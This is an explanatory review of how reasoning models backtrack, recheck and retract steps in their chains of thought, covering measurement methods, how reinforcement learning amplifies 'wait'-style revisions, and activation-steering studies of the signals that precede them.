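# Backtracking and retraction in the chains of thought of reasoning models

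## Reasoning traces and what counts as a revision

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out a long stretch of reasoning before it answers. Researchers call that text the chain of thought, or the trace. In it, the model may break off a calculation with "wait", go over a step again, take back a result, or switch to another method. A revision is any point in the trace where the model returns to something it has already stated. Such passages became widely known in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" in its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Many readers have taken them as a sign that models catch their own mistakes. Researchers disagree about this, partly because they count different things as revisions.

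### How a model writes a trace

A language model produces text in tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary from all the text so far. A sampling procedure picks one token, the software appends it to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer input. The model generates reasoning text in the same way. The essay *what is reasoning* uses gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with open weights (anyone can download its parameters and run it), as an example. In gpt-oss, special marker tokens set the reasoning apart and a parser sorts it into a separate stream, but the text between the markers is generated like any other text.

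Nothing in this loop removes a token, so a false statement in a trace remains part of the input for every later token. The model can correct it only by adding a sentence that contradicts it and then a replacement. The trace keeps both versions, whereas someone drafting an essay can delete a bad paragraph without readers ever learning of it. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) likens traces in this respect to improvised speech, where later words can depend on earlier ones but not the reverse. Keeping both versions helps researchers, who can see the corrections in the trace. But a withdrawal is effective only if later steps stop using the withdrawn claim, which is still in the input.

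How often such passages appear depends on training. In reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, the model attempts the same problem several times, a program compares each final answer with the known solution, and training makes the text of successful attempts more probable and the text of failed ones less so. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, a "wait" that repaired an error receives the same credit as one that led nowhere, provided both attempts ended correctly. Developers can also reward the trace itself. In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) trained models to find the best explanation for a set of observations. They added two scores to the outcome reward, neither of which rewarded revision as such. A second model read the trace and assigned one score for covering the evidence and another for reasoning from the evidence towards the explanation.

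### Four kinds of revision

A recheck tests an earlier step or answer again, whether or not anything changes. A retraction withdraws a conclusion that the same trace stated earlier. Backtracking gives up the current line of reasoning and resumes from an earlier point. An approach switch leaves one method for another, even if the first contained no error. These categories overlap in practice, since a failed recheck usually turns into a retraction, and a retraction can lead to backtracking over several steps.

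Here is an invented trace that contains one of each. The problem is to find the larger of two whole numbers that add up to 20 and multiply to 84.

1. The question asks for the larger number rather than for both. I will go through pairs that multiply to 84.
2. Take 4. Its partner is 21, and 4 + 21 = 25, too big. Back to the list of pairs: take 7. Its partner is 12, and 7 + 12 = 19, too small.
3. Alternatively, write the numbers as 10 + d and 10 − d. Then 100 − d² = 84, so d = 4.
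4. The larger number is 10 − 4 = 6.
5. Wait, that sign should be a plus. The larger number is 10 + 4 = 14.
6. Check: 14 × 6 = 84 and 14 + 6 = 20. The answer is 14.

Line 2 is a backtrack, because the pair with 4 fails and the reasoning resumes from the list of pairs. Line 3 is an approach switch. The first method had no error and was one pair away from the solution. Line 5 retracts the 6 from line 4, and line 6 rechecks the 14.

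The trace also contains three candidate answers, which are full answers given before the trace ends: 6, then 14, then 14 again. The retraction in line 5 is a corrective revision because it replaces a wrong candidate with the right one. The recheck in line 6 leaves the candidate unchanged, so it is confirmatory.

Published studies seldom make these same distinctions. Many use "backtracking" for all four kinds. Salimi and colleagues use it more narrowly, for explicitly identifying a flaw and changing direction, which would leave out the switch in line 3. The most detailed scheme comes from Lee and colleagues, who turn a trace into a graph of sentences and part-sentences and label the links between them. They have separate labels for a plan to verify an earlier step, a move from one plan to an alternative, and a statement that contradicts or corrects an earlier one, as well as others for expressions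 of doubt. Their "backtrack" label covers both backtracking and the approach switch as defined above.

### Counting them

The simplest way to detect revision is to search for a list of phrases. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2026), a paper on models that predict the products of chemical reactions, prints its list in full. The list includes "wait", "hmm", "actually" and "I made a mistake", but also "instead", "rather than", "alternatively" and "on the other hand". In the invented trace, it matches three times: "rather than" in line 1, "alternatively" in line 3 and "wait" in line 5. The first match is not a revision. The search also misses the backtracking in line 2 and the recheck in line 6, because neither uses a listed phrase.

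A second way is to have another language model read the trace and mark the revisions. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to do this on traces from twelve models, with a separate rubric for each of three problem sets. For MATH, which contains competition problems, the rubric counts changes of method and new attempts after a failed one, but excludes minor arithmetic corrections. For GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, the rubric explicitly includes corrections of constants, formulas and sign errors. A judge that followed the MATH wording closely would mark lines 2 and 3 of the invented trace. Line 5 is less clear because it opens with a listed keyword but only corrects a sign, and the exclusion of minor corrections is a reason to leave it out. Under the GPQA wording, line 5 clearly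 counts and line 3 does on a fair reading, but trying the next pair in line 2 matches nothing on the list.

The remaining method extracts the successive candidate answers and compares them, regardless of wording. By this measure, the invented trace contains one change, from 6 to 14.

| Line | Kind of revision | Phrase list | Judge, MATH rubric | Judge, GPQA rubric | Candidate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
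| 1 | none | match | – | – | – |
| 2 | backtracking | – | marked | – | – |
| 3 | approach switch | match | marked | marked | – |
| 5 | retraction | match | – | marked | change |
| 6 | recheck | – | – | – | – |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The two rubrics give the same total, but only one line counts under both. None of the methods detects the recheck, although a phrase list probably would have if the line had begun "let me re-check".

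### How far to trust the counts

Aneesh and colleagues call their list of phrases a "surface measure", note that nobody has yet validated it against hand labels, and use it only to compare one condition with another. They froze the list before generating any of the outputs they meant to compare, which protects against choosing phrases to suit the result but doesn't show that the phrases mark real revisions. The measure depends heavily on the word "wait", which makes up 87% of the matches in the part of the list meant to catch reversals. Leaving it out cuts the rate for Qwen3-8B, the open-weight model they started from, from 11.9 to 6.2 matches per 1,000 tokens.

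A crude measure may be good enough for large differences. Every trace from the original Qwen3-8B contained at least one listed phrase, compared with about 11% of the traces the team then trained it on, and no plausible amount of miscounting would close that gap. For smaller differences, a phrase count can suggest a change in revision that a more direct measure doesn't show. When the team told the trained model to consider alternatives before answering, the phrase rate more than doubled, from 0.27 to 0.66 per 1,000 tokens, but the share of traces in which one written-down molecule was replaced by a different one barely changed, from 8.0% to 7.8%.

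Comparing candidate answers is also difficult. Aneesh and colleagues had to convert every molecule to a standard notation so that the same structure written in two ways would not be counted as a change. Even then, the extracted structures included intermediates and by-products as well as proposed answers. In traces with at least one change, the last structure matched the final answer in only 36% to 69% of cases, depending on the training stage and the prompt. This is less of a problem in mathematics, since a final number is easier to recognise. But the method misses everything that happens before the model reaches a full answer. Lee and colleagues counted about 19 local checks per trace, in which the model tests a step partway through the reasoning, compared with about 6 checks of a finished answer.

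Model judges can use context, which phrase lists cannot, and Roytburg and colleagues tested theirs against two human annotators on 60 traces. They report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.71 for whether a trace contained any backtracking, but only 0.23 for the exact number of backtracking steps. In the team's example, a trace lists four possible approaches in a row, and a reader could count four backtracks, one, or none. The judge and the humans agreed much better on which traces backtracked more than others, so the team reports its results as rankings of models. Ranking does not correct for the different rubrics used for MATH and GPQA. Counts on the two benchmarks measure somewhat different things, so comparing mathematics with science would partly compare the instructions to the judge.

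Human annotators can agree closely when the labelling scheme is detailed enough. In *ReasoningFlow*, their agreement on the links between steps reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, these annotators had designed the scheme and worked from a shared division of the text into steps. The best language model tested on the same task scored 0.65 out of 1 against the human labels. Large studies need automatic labels, so they mostly have to accept labels of about that quality or use a cruder method.

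### Which traces outsiders can read

All of this requires the actual text of the trace, which the largest American laboratories withhold for their hosted models. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Thinking*, which covers models up to Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, states that developers receive a summary of the reasoning written by a different model and that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Recent models omit even the summary by default, and several may also refuse requests to reveal their reasoning in the answer. OpenAI also hides the raw reasoning tokens and offers summaries on request, according to the edition of its *Reasoning models* written for GPT-5.5. Google's *Gemini thinking* says that the company provides "thought summaries", and a newer page in Japanese, *Gemini の思考*, describes summaries accompanied by an encrypted signature for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

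Access to full reasoning traces used to be wider, at least at Anthropic. *Extended thinking*, Amazon's guide to using Claude through its cloud service, AWS, says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while customers had to contact their account team to get full thinking from the Claude 4 models.

Summaries are a poor substitute for raw reasoning traces when studying revision. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but they may well omit a dead end that the model abandoned after two lines or a check that found nothing. Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash out of their study for this reason. Aneesh and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, but only on their final answers, and their phrase counts cover only open-weight models. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return the raw reasoning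 of its open-weight model and adds that its hosted models will not offer this for the time being. The public evidence on revision is therefore mostly about DeepSeek-R1, the Qwen family, gpt-oss and their relatives. The closed models may revise in much the same way, but outsiders cannot check.

### Three senses of "genuine error detection"

Even a perfect count of revisions would not show whether a model that writes "wait" has detected anything. The claim that it has can mean three things, and each needs a different kind of experiment.

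It can be a claim about an internal signal: that a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute at each token, differ systematically after a false step from what they would be after a correct one. In the invented trace, the activations after "10 − 4 = 6" would have to differ measurably from those after "10 + 4 = 14", before any "wait" appears. Researchers look for such differences with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from activations.

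Calling a passage a revision can also be a claim about behaviour, that revisions follow real errors more often than they follow correct steps. To test this, an experimenter could replace a wrong sum in the trace with the correct one, leave the earlier lines unchanged, and let the model continue from there. If "wait" appears just as often as before, the model is using the word as a habit of style.

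The claim can also be about the revision's effect on the answer. To test this, the experimenter would cut line 5 and see whether the model still arrives at 14. A revision may look sincere even if removing it wouldn't change the answer.

Detecting an error, revising in response to it, and improving the answer do not always occur together. A model could have a clear internal signal of error and keep writing without revising, so a probe that reads error from the activations does not establish that the model uses that information. A model could also interrupt itself every few lines, whether or not it had made an error, and still answer more questions correctly because some interruptions happen to follow a mistake. A rise in accuracy from revising therefore does not establish that errors trigger the revisions. Even when an error does trigger a "wait", the model can still reach the same wrong answer.

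## How reinforcement learning makes models turn back

Training with an outcome reward can make revision more common, even though the reward never scores revision directly, because the algorithm applies the final answer's score to every token of the trace, including each "wait". A short calculation shows why this happens and when it should not.

### From one score to every token

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes the algorithm behind the company's reasoning models, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of traces, and a program gives each trace i a reward r_i. The program then computes the trace's advantage, a measure of how much better it did than the rest of its group:

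A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

The sign of the advantage decides whether the update makes the trace's tokens more or less probable in their context.

If a model writes eight traces for one question and three are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. Each correct trace gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77. The eight advantages add up to zero, so the update raises the probability of the correct traces relative to the wrong ones.

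Suppose that four of the eight traces contain a "wait". If two of those four are correct, their advantages sum to 2 × 1.291 − 2 × 0.775 ≈ +1.03, the other four sum to −1.03, and "wait" becomes more likely. If only one of the four is correct, the signs swap and "wait" becomes less likely. In general, if n traces contain "wait" and a share p_w of them are correct, their advantages sum to n(p_w − p)/s, where p is the share correct in the whole group and s is the standard deviation. This sum is positive only when traces with "wait" succeed more often than the rest.

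Adding up whole traces is a simplification, because the update changes the probability of "wait" after a particular stretch of text. Over many samples, the effect depends on whether continuing with "wait" earns more reward on average than continuing with something else from the same point. Traces that contain a slip probably fail more often than clean ones, and "wait" may be more common in them. It can still become more likely after a slip if stopping there earns more reward on average than carrying on.

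Reinforcement learning can also encourage useless revision. A model uses the same parameters in all contexts, so training that makes it more likely to write "wait" where that helped can also make "wait" more likely in places where it does nothing. Rechecking a correct step rarely changes the answer, and a reward based only on the final answer doesn't penalize the extra tokens.

If every trace in a group is right, or every trace is wrong, the rewards are identical and all the advantages are zero. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SRPO*, a report from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, found that nearly half of their groups had identical rewards, typically because the question was too easy. The model also learns nothing from a question it never solves, even if it writes "wait" many times in its attempts.

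### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The prompt asked for reasoning followed by an answer, with no advice on how to reason. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning between the right tags. Training ran for 10,400 steps with 16 traces per question. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

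The "aha moment" comes from an intermediate version of the model. The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. The model squares both sides twice, reaches a fourth-degree equation and then writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It writes that it will re-evaluate the solution step by step and squares the original equation again, so it backtracks to the first line. It is harder to tell whether it corrected anything, because the algebra DeepSeek-AI printed before the interruption is correct, and the excerpt omits some lines and stops before any answer.

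*DeepSeek-R1* also uses "aha moment" for a sudden increase in the word "wait" during training. The supplement to the version published in *Nature*, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), gives counts for ten reflective words that three experts chose: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". Their combined count rose gradually to between five and seven times its starting level. But "wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

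These are counts rather than rates per token, and the traces grew steadily longer over the same period, so part of the five- to sevenfold rise may come from the extra text. The list also includes "but" and "however", which appear in many sentences that revise nothing. Extra text can't easily explain the spike in "wait", since a nearly absent word would stay rare in a longer trace. But the spike came at about the same time as step 8,200, when DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum trace length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens and, it reports, accuracy and length both jumped. The longer limit might have let long, self-interrupting attempts at hard problems finish and earn a reward for the first time. One training run isn't enough to distinguish that effect from a change that would have happened anyway.

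Part of the growth in length may be an artefact of the training objective. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard form of GRPO divides each trace's contribution to the update by its number of tokens. In the worked example, a wrong trace has an advantage of −0.77, so each token gets −0.00077 if the trace has 1,000 tokens and about −0.00019 if it has 4,000. Training therefore penalises long wrong answers less per token than short ones, and wrong answers tend to lengthen. This bias reduces the per-token penalty on traces that keep reconsidering and still fail. Among correct answers, it favours the short ones. When the team removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation, wrong answers stopped growing progressively longer.

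### Growth without a jump

Other training runs show a smoother rise. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Over the first 1,800 steps, the words "check" and "verify" slowly became more common, with no sudden jump. Some self-reflection and exploration of alternatives had appeared by step 10, and the team concluded that there is probably no distinct "aha moment". These habits were probably there from the beginning, since ten steps is very little training and the starting model had already been through instruction training.

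Xie and colleagues also compared scores for answers with and without certain words. Answers containing "wait", "verify" or "re-evaluate" scored higher, and answers containing "recheck" scored lower. The team suggests that "recheck" signals uncertainty about the answer. These results need caution because answers with "re-evaluate" scored much higher while those with "reevaluate" scored lower, and spelling doesn't affect the quality of reasoning, although the second spelling almost never appeared. The comparison also appears to pool puzzles of different sizes, so answers containing a word could score higher because the model uses that word on easier puzzles. GRPO avoids this problem because all the traces in a group answer the same question.

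Zhang and colleagues, starting from the base model Qwen2.5-32B, also saw a gradual rise, with little sign of checking early in training and much more later. They counted responses that contained at least one phrase from three lists: rechecking ("recheck", "double check"), hesitation ("wait", "but", "maybe", "aha") and exploration ("another way", "hold on"). This measure is even more sensitive to response length than a raw count. If a listed word turned up at random once every 2,000 tokens, about 39% of 1,000-token responses would contain one, compared with about 86% of 4,000-token responses, even though the model hesitated at the same rate.

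The subject of the training questions also affected how much the models reasoned. Models trained only on mathematics gave longer responses and checked their steps, even on programming tasks. Models trained only on programming gave short answers with very little explicit reasoning, even though the outcome reward for code was just as strict. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained on mathematics before adding code.

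### Created or amplified

Under the advantage formula, reinforcement learning can make reflection more likely only if the model already reflects in some of its sampled traces. This suggests a more modest role for training than the one described in *DeepSeek-R1*, which presents reflection as something that reinforcement learning produced without anyone teaching it.

Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 MATH questions and found that it already produced a fair number of self-reflections before reinforcement learning, including some with the words "Aha" and "wait". In one answer about Pascal's triangle, the model writes "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Using both a keyword search and a model judge, the team found similar passages in nearly every base model it tested. DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but its reflections did not necessarily coincide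 with higher accuracy.

DeepSeek-AI's own account of the training data is close to what the critics argue. The *Nature* supplement states that the company added no synthetic text to the base model's pretraining data, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI models. It adds that the base model had seen many reasoning traces, and that reinforcement learning could pick out and strengthen the good ones.

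In the broadest test, *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tracked the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. They examined 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from base models that almost never used the word. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. But in 17 of the 18 runs, "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens, and other openers such as "hmm" and "hold on" did not take its place.

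| Model | Training stage | Accuracy on MATH-500 | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | reinforcement learning, base without the word | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | reinforcement learning, base without the word | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | fine-tuning on reasoning traces | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
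| OLMo-3 7B | mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B RL-Zero | reinforcement learning, base with the word | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |

General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B is the one exception. Its base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, and Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was latent there because Qwen3's pretraining included extra reasoning and synthetic data. In OLMo-3, whose developers released checkpoints from every stage of training, the word appeared during mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and the finished base model, when the developers added reasoning traces to the data. Reinforcement learning then more than doubled its rate. But reinforcement learning doesn't always amplify the word, even when it is already present. A GRPO recipe without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model did not multiply its rate from the same base,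 and the team's own recipe removed a habit of writing "wait" that a model had learned in fine-tuning.

The evidence for amplification is strong for the word itself, though it traces the word's appearance to a training stage, not to particular examples. The evidence is weaker for revision in general, because a model can test a result and drop it without using any of the usual openers, as in line 2 of the invented trace.

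Developers can also reward longer reasoning directly. Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, trained several Llama and Qwen models. With an outcome reward alone, backtracking and similar behaviour emerged only in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and only in mathematics. When the team added a small reward for writing more intermediate steps, it emerged in every model they tried, in both mathematics and code. In one trace, a Llama model calculates that a side of a rectangle has length zero, rejects the result, and goes back ten steps to where it had derived two conflicting expressions. The retraction responds to a real contradiction, but an unnecessary recheck would have earned the same reward for extra steps. Ye and colleagues say that such behaviour was already present in the pretraining data, but less common than ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

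### Two small models and a number game

If reinforcement learning mostly amplifies what a model already does, then changing the model's behavior before training should change what training achieves. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to hit a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

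They trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, for 250 steps each, with four traces per problem. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older relative of GRPO that uses a second model to estimate how well a trace is going. Both models started out poor at the game. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate. It finished at about 60% accuracy, compared with about 30% for Llama.

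The team used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to look for four behaviours in the traces: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. They counted any explicit contradiction and replacement of an earlier step as backtracking, so the category includes retractions. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama did. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed more of them than the small one but still backtracked little. As Qwen improved, it verified and backtracked more. Later in training it often stopped commenting on failed attempts ("8*35 is 280 which is too high") and tried one combination after another, so counting such phrases would have suggested that it was revising less.

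So far this is only a correlation between two models that differ in many ways. To test for a causal link, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown traces with chosen behaviours, fine-tuned both models on them, a step they call priming, and then ran the same reinforcement learning. Five sets of examples contained backtracking, either alone, with one of the other three behaviours, or with all of them. After priming on these sets, both models improved substantially, and Llama matched or exceeded the unprimed Qwen. When the examples contained all four behaviours, verification and backtracking became more frequent during reinforcement learning, while setting subgoals and working backwards declined. Each of these last two persisted when it was the only behaviour paired with backtracking in the examples.

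Two control sets tested whether the extra length alone was enough. One had empty reasoning, and the other had placeholder tokens matched in length to the real examples. Llama stayed at roughly 30–35% with either set, about where it had been without priming. The empty examples harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the useful behaviours.

The team then primed Llama only on traces that had the right behaviours but ended in wrong answers. Llama did as well as it had after priming on correct solutions. This can work because the examples supply moves such as testing a total and trying another combination, and the outcome reward then strengthens the uses of those moves that lead to correct answers.

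Models can also learn the behaviours from ordinary text. After further pretraining on mathematical web pages filtered to emphasise the four behaviours, Llama's improvement followed the same trajectory as Qwen's.

However, the priming experiment can't separate the benefit of backtracking from the benefit of seeing any sensible worked solution to a Countdown problem, because all five sets of examples contained backtracking and the controls contained no reasoning at all. The counts of behaviours also depend on a model judge, and Kou and colleagues found that such judges' labels can show the opposite trends in revision from human labels.

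### How much backtracking to start with

In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) used search programs to write sets of training examples, each with a fixed number of backtracks, including none. Every example was a sensible solution, and only the number of backtracks varied between sets. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on each set before reinforcement learning. The tasks were Countdown, Sudoku and Arc 1D, in which the model has to infer a rule that turns one row of numbers into another.

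| Task | Accuracy before training | After training, no backtracks in examples | Best number of backtracks | Accuracy at the best number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D | 1.8% | 90.8% | 0 | 90.8% |
| Countdown | 0.4% | 38.9% | 1 | 69.7% |
| Sudoku | 0% | 14.4% | 5 | 28.9% |

In Countdown, a single backtrack per example added about 31 percentage points over clean solutions, so the detours themselves helped in that game. But on Arc 1D, each increase in backtracking lowered accuracy, and on Sudoku, training degenerated with either one backtrack or ten. Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems need more backtracking in the starting examples. Three tasks are weak evidence for that rule, especially since the examples for Arc 1D came from a different kind of search than those for the other two.

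Without examples of backtracking or of optimal solutions, reinforcement learning on Sudoku had nothing to amplify, and the reward stuck at 0.1 out of 1. The model received that 0.1 for correct formatting, and the other 0.9 required a correct answer.

Cai and colleagues agree with Gandhi and colleagues that the example traces a model learns from before reinforcement learning don't need correct answers. They took Countdown traces from QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, and sorted them into three groups: those with correct answers, those with wrong answers and those with no readable answer. Models trained on each group reached similar rewards after reinforcement learning. But the traces did have to address the problems they were paired with. When the researchers paired each problem with a trace written for a different one, accuracy after training was 0% on all three tasks.

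On some tasks, models can improve without backtracking. In a wider test on eight tasks, the team fine-tuned the model on short traces from its own earlier training runs, which rarely contained anything like "wait". This improved later reinforcement learning on all but Countdown and Sudoku, the two tasks where systematic search helps most. Nearly all of this evidence comes from one model with 3 billion parameters solving puzzles, and the team acknowledges that results may differ for harder mathematics.

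### A proof in a path-finding model

*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) proves that reinforcement learning can teach efficient backtracking in a simplified setting, where reasoning is a walk through a graph. The walk starts at a fork with W branches. Each branch passes through K "diamonds", which are pairs of nodes joined by L parallel edges, and ends in a leaf. The task is to reach one particular leaf. The model chooses each step based only on the edge it has just crossed and its direction of travel, not on which leaf is the target, so it picks a branch blindly and usually has to come back.

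Before post-training, the model chooses uniformly among the edges at each node, which makes it hard to retreat. Each time the walk crosses a diamond on its way back, one edge leads on towards the fork and L edges lead back into the diamond, so the chance of continuing the retreat is 1/(L + 1).

Wei and Kim compare two ways of improving this model. The first is supervised fine-tuning on shortest paths from the start to a leaf. These paths contain no retreats, so the model learns to move forward reliably but gets no better at retreating. A single wrong turn during a retreat now takes it all the way out to the leaf again, so it has to pass all K diamonds without a wrong turn, and the expected number of steps grows as W × L^K. The second is reinforcement learning on the model's own walks, which include dead ends and retreats. The model learns to keep going back once it has turned round, and the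 expected number of steps grows as W × K. Ignoring constant factors, with W = 3 branches and L = 5 parallel edges, fine-tuning gives 375 steps for three diamonds and about 29 million for ten, while reinforcement learning gives 9 and 30.

The advantage comes from the training data as much as from the algorithm. Wei and Kim also prove that supervised fine-tuning on walks from the reinforcement-trained model teaches the base model to backtrack as efficiently, up to constant factors. This fits Kou and colleagues' finding that, of the 14 models they traced to base models that didn't use "wait", 13 began using it after fine-tuning on reasoning traces.

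The proof doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning creates backtracking or strengthens an existing tendency. In a summary for ICML, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, Wei and Kim write that the ability is "not natively present in the base model". Yet their base model already takes every backward step with some probability, and training makes those steps reliable.

The reward in the proof also differs from the one used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The proof uses a reward of 1 for reaching the target, minus a penalty for every step. A walk ends only at the target, and on a finite graph like this one even a random walk eventually gets there, so every walk receives the same 1. Only the length penalty makes one walk's reward differ from another's, and the model learns to backtrack because wandering adds steps that lower the reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training had no such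 penalty, only a maximum length. Wei and Kim expect a fixed limit to have a similar effect but don't prove it.

Other assumptions remove much of what makes revision difficult for a language model. The model in the proof has no memory of the branches it has tried and can't use the question to choose a better one. Its dead ends are also unmistakable, because a leaf has only one edge and the walk must turn back there whether or not the model has learned anything. In a real trace, the next line can build on a wrong sum, and no step in the proof corresponds to noticing the mistake.

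## Signals inside the model before a revision

A model computes the probability of "wait" from its activations, so some signal in them must precede every "wait". Researchers need to determine whether that signal tracks an error in the preceding step, low confidence in the current approach, or only the fact that "wait" is a likely next word.

### A direction from two averages

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and every layer adds its result to a running list of several thousand numbers, the residual stream. Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with that many dimensions. To find a direction associated with revision, they record the activations at tokens shortly before a "wait" and at tokens elsewhere, average each group, and subtract:

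v = mean(activations before "wait") − mean(activations elsewhere)

Suppose each token's activation had only two numbers. If two tokens before a "wait" have the activations (3, 1) and (5, 1), their mean is (4, 1). If two other tokens have (1, 2) and (1, 0), their mean is (1, 1). Subtracting the second mean from the first gives the direction (3, 0). Its second number is zero because both groups have the same average there, so a probe based on this direction would use only the first number of any new token's activation.

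Researchers then test whether the direction affects what the model writes. Steering adds a multiple of v to the activations during generation. If v is (3, 0), adding it once to an activation of (2, 5) gives (5, 5). Ablation removes the activation's component along v, which turns the original (2, 5) into (0, 5). If steering makes "wait" more frequent, the direction can influence the word. If ablation makes it rarer, the model normally relies on something along that direction. Strong steering can move the activations to values that the model never produces by itself, so a steering effect alone doesn't show that the model normally revises this way.

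Neither test identifies what the direction represents. "Wait" usually opens a sentence, so the token before it is often closing punctuation, and a comparison with unmatched tokens would produce a direction that represents full stops. To avoid this, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, compared the last token before each "wait" with identical tokens that had no "wait" in the next 100 tokens.

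### What the base model already has

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of it that DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1. The team used OpenAI's GPT-4o to mark the backtracking sentences in 300 traces. They fed these traces to both models and computed a direction for each model from its activations at layer 10 of 32. The activations came from a five-token window that began 12 tokens before the backtracking sentence, usually at the start of the previous sentence.

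The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. Adding either of them to the distilled model's activations made it write many more backtracking words. With the distilled model's own direction, "wait" and "hmm" rose from 0.7% of all words to 2.1% at a moderate strength and 52.4% at the most effective one, where the text was no longer backtracking in any useful sense. In one steered trace about the largest prime factor of 1011, the model repeatedly restarts the same sum of digits. The base model never wrote either word with either direction added.

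The base model's activations already differ in the text leading up to backtracking, but the base model doesn't turn that difference into a "wait". Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed an existing representation instead of building the whole mechanism from scratch. They also ruled out the simpler explanation that the direction they used for steering just makes the word "wait" more probable. They applied the logit lens, which multiplies the direction by the matrix that turns activations into token scores, and found that the base model's layer-10 direction favoured neither "wait" nor "but". Directions from later layers did favour these words, but steered less well.

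The training was fine-tuning on another model's traces, so the result may not apply to reinforcement learning. The measure also counts only two words, so it could miss revisions by the steered base model.

The direction also makes a poor probe. It is present at tokens throughout a trace, and Ward and colleagues found that it can occur without backtracking and that backtracking can occur without it. They suspect that it is one of several signals that together lead to a revision. Adding random noise to the activations also produced some extra "wait" tokens in coherent text, though far fewer than the direction did, so part of the direction's effect could be a response to any disturbance. They also investigated whether the direction represents uncertainty, but the results were inconclusive.

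Zhu and colleagues attribute more of the ability to reflect to pretraining. They found reflection in only 0.6% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers to MATH-500 questions. When they gave the model traces from its distilled counterpart, cut off just before a "wait", it reflected in 18.6% of cases, compared with nearly 100% for the distilled model. The traces' conversational style ("Okay, so I need to") may explain part of the increase, because "wait" is more likely to follow such text than textbook prose.

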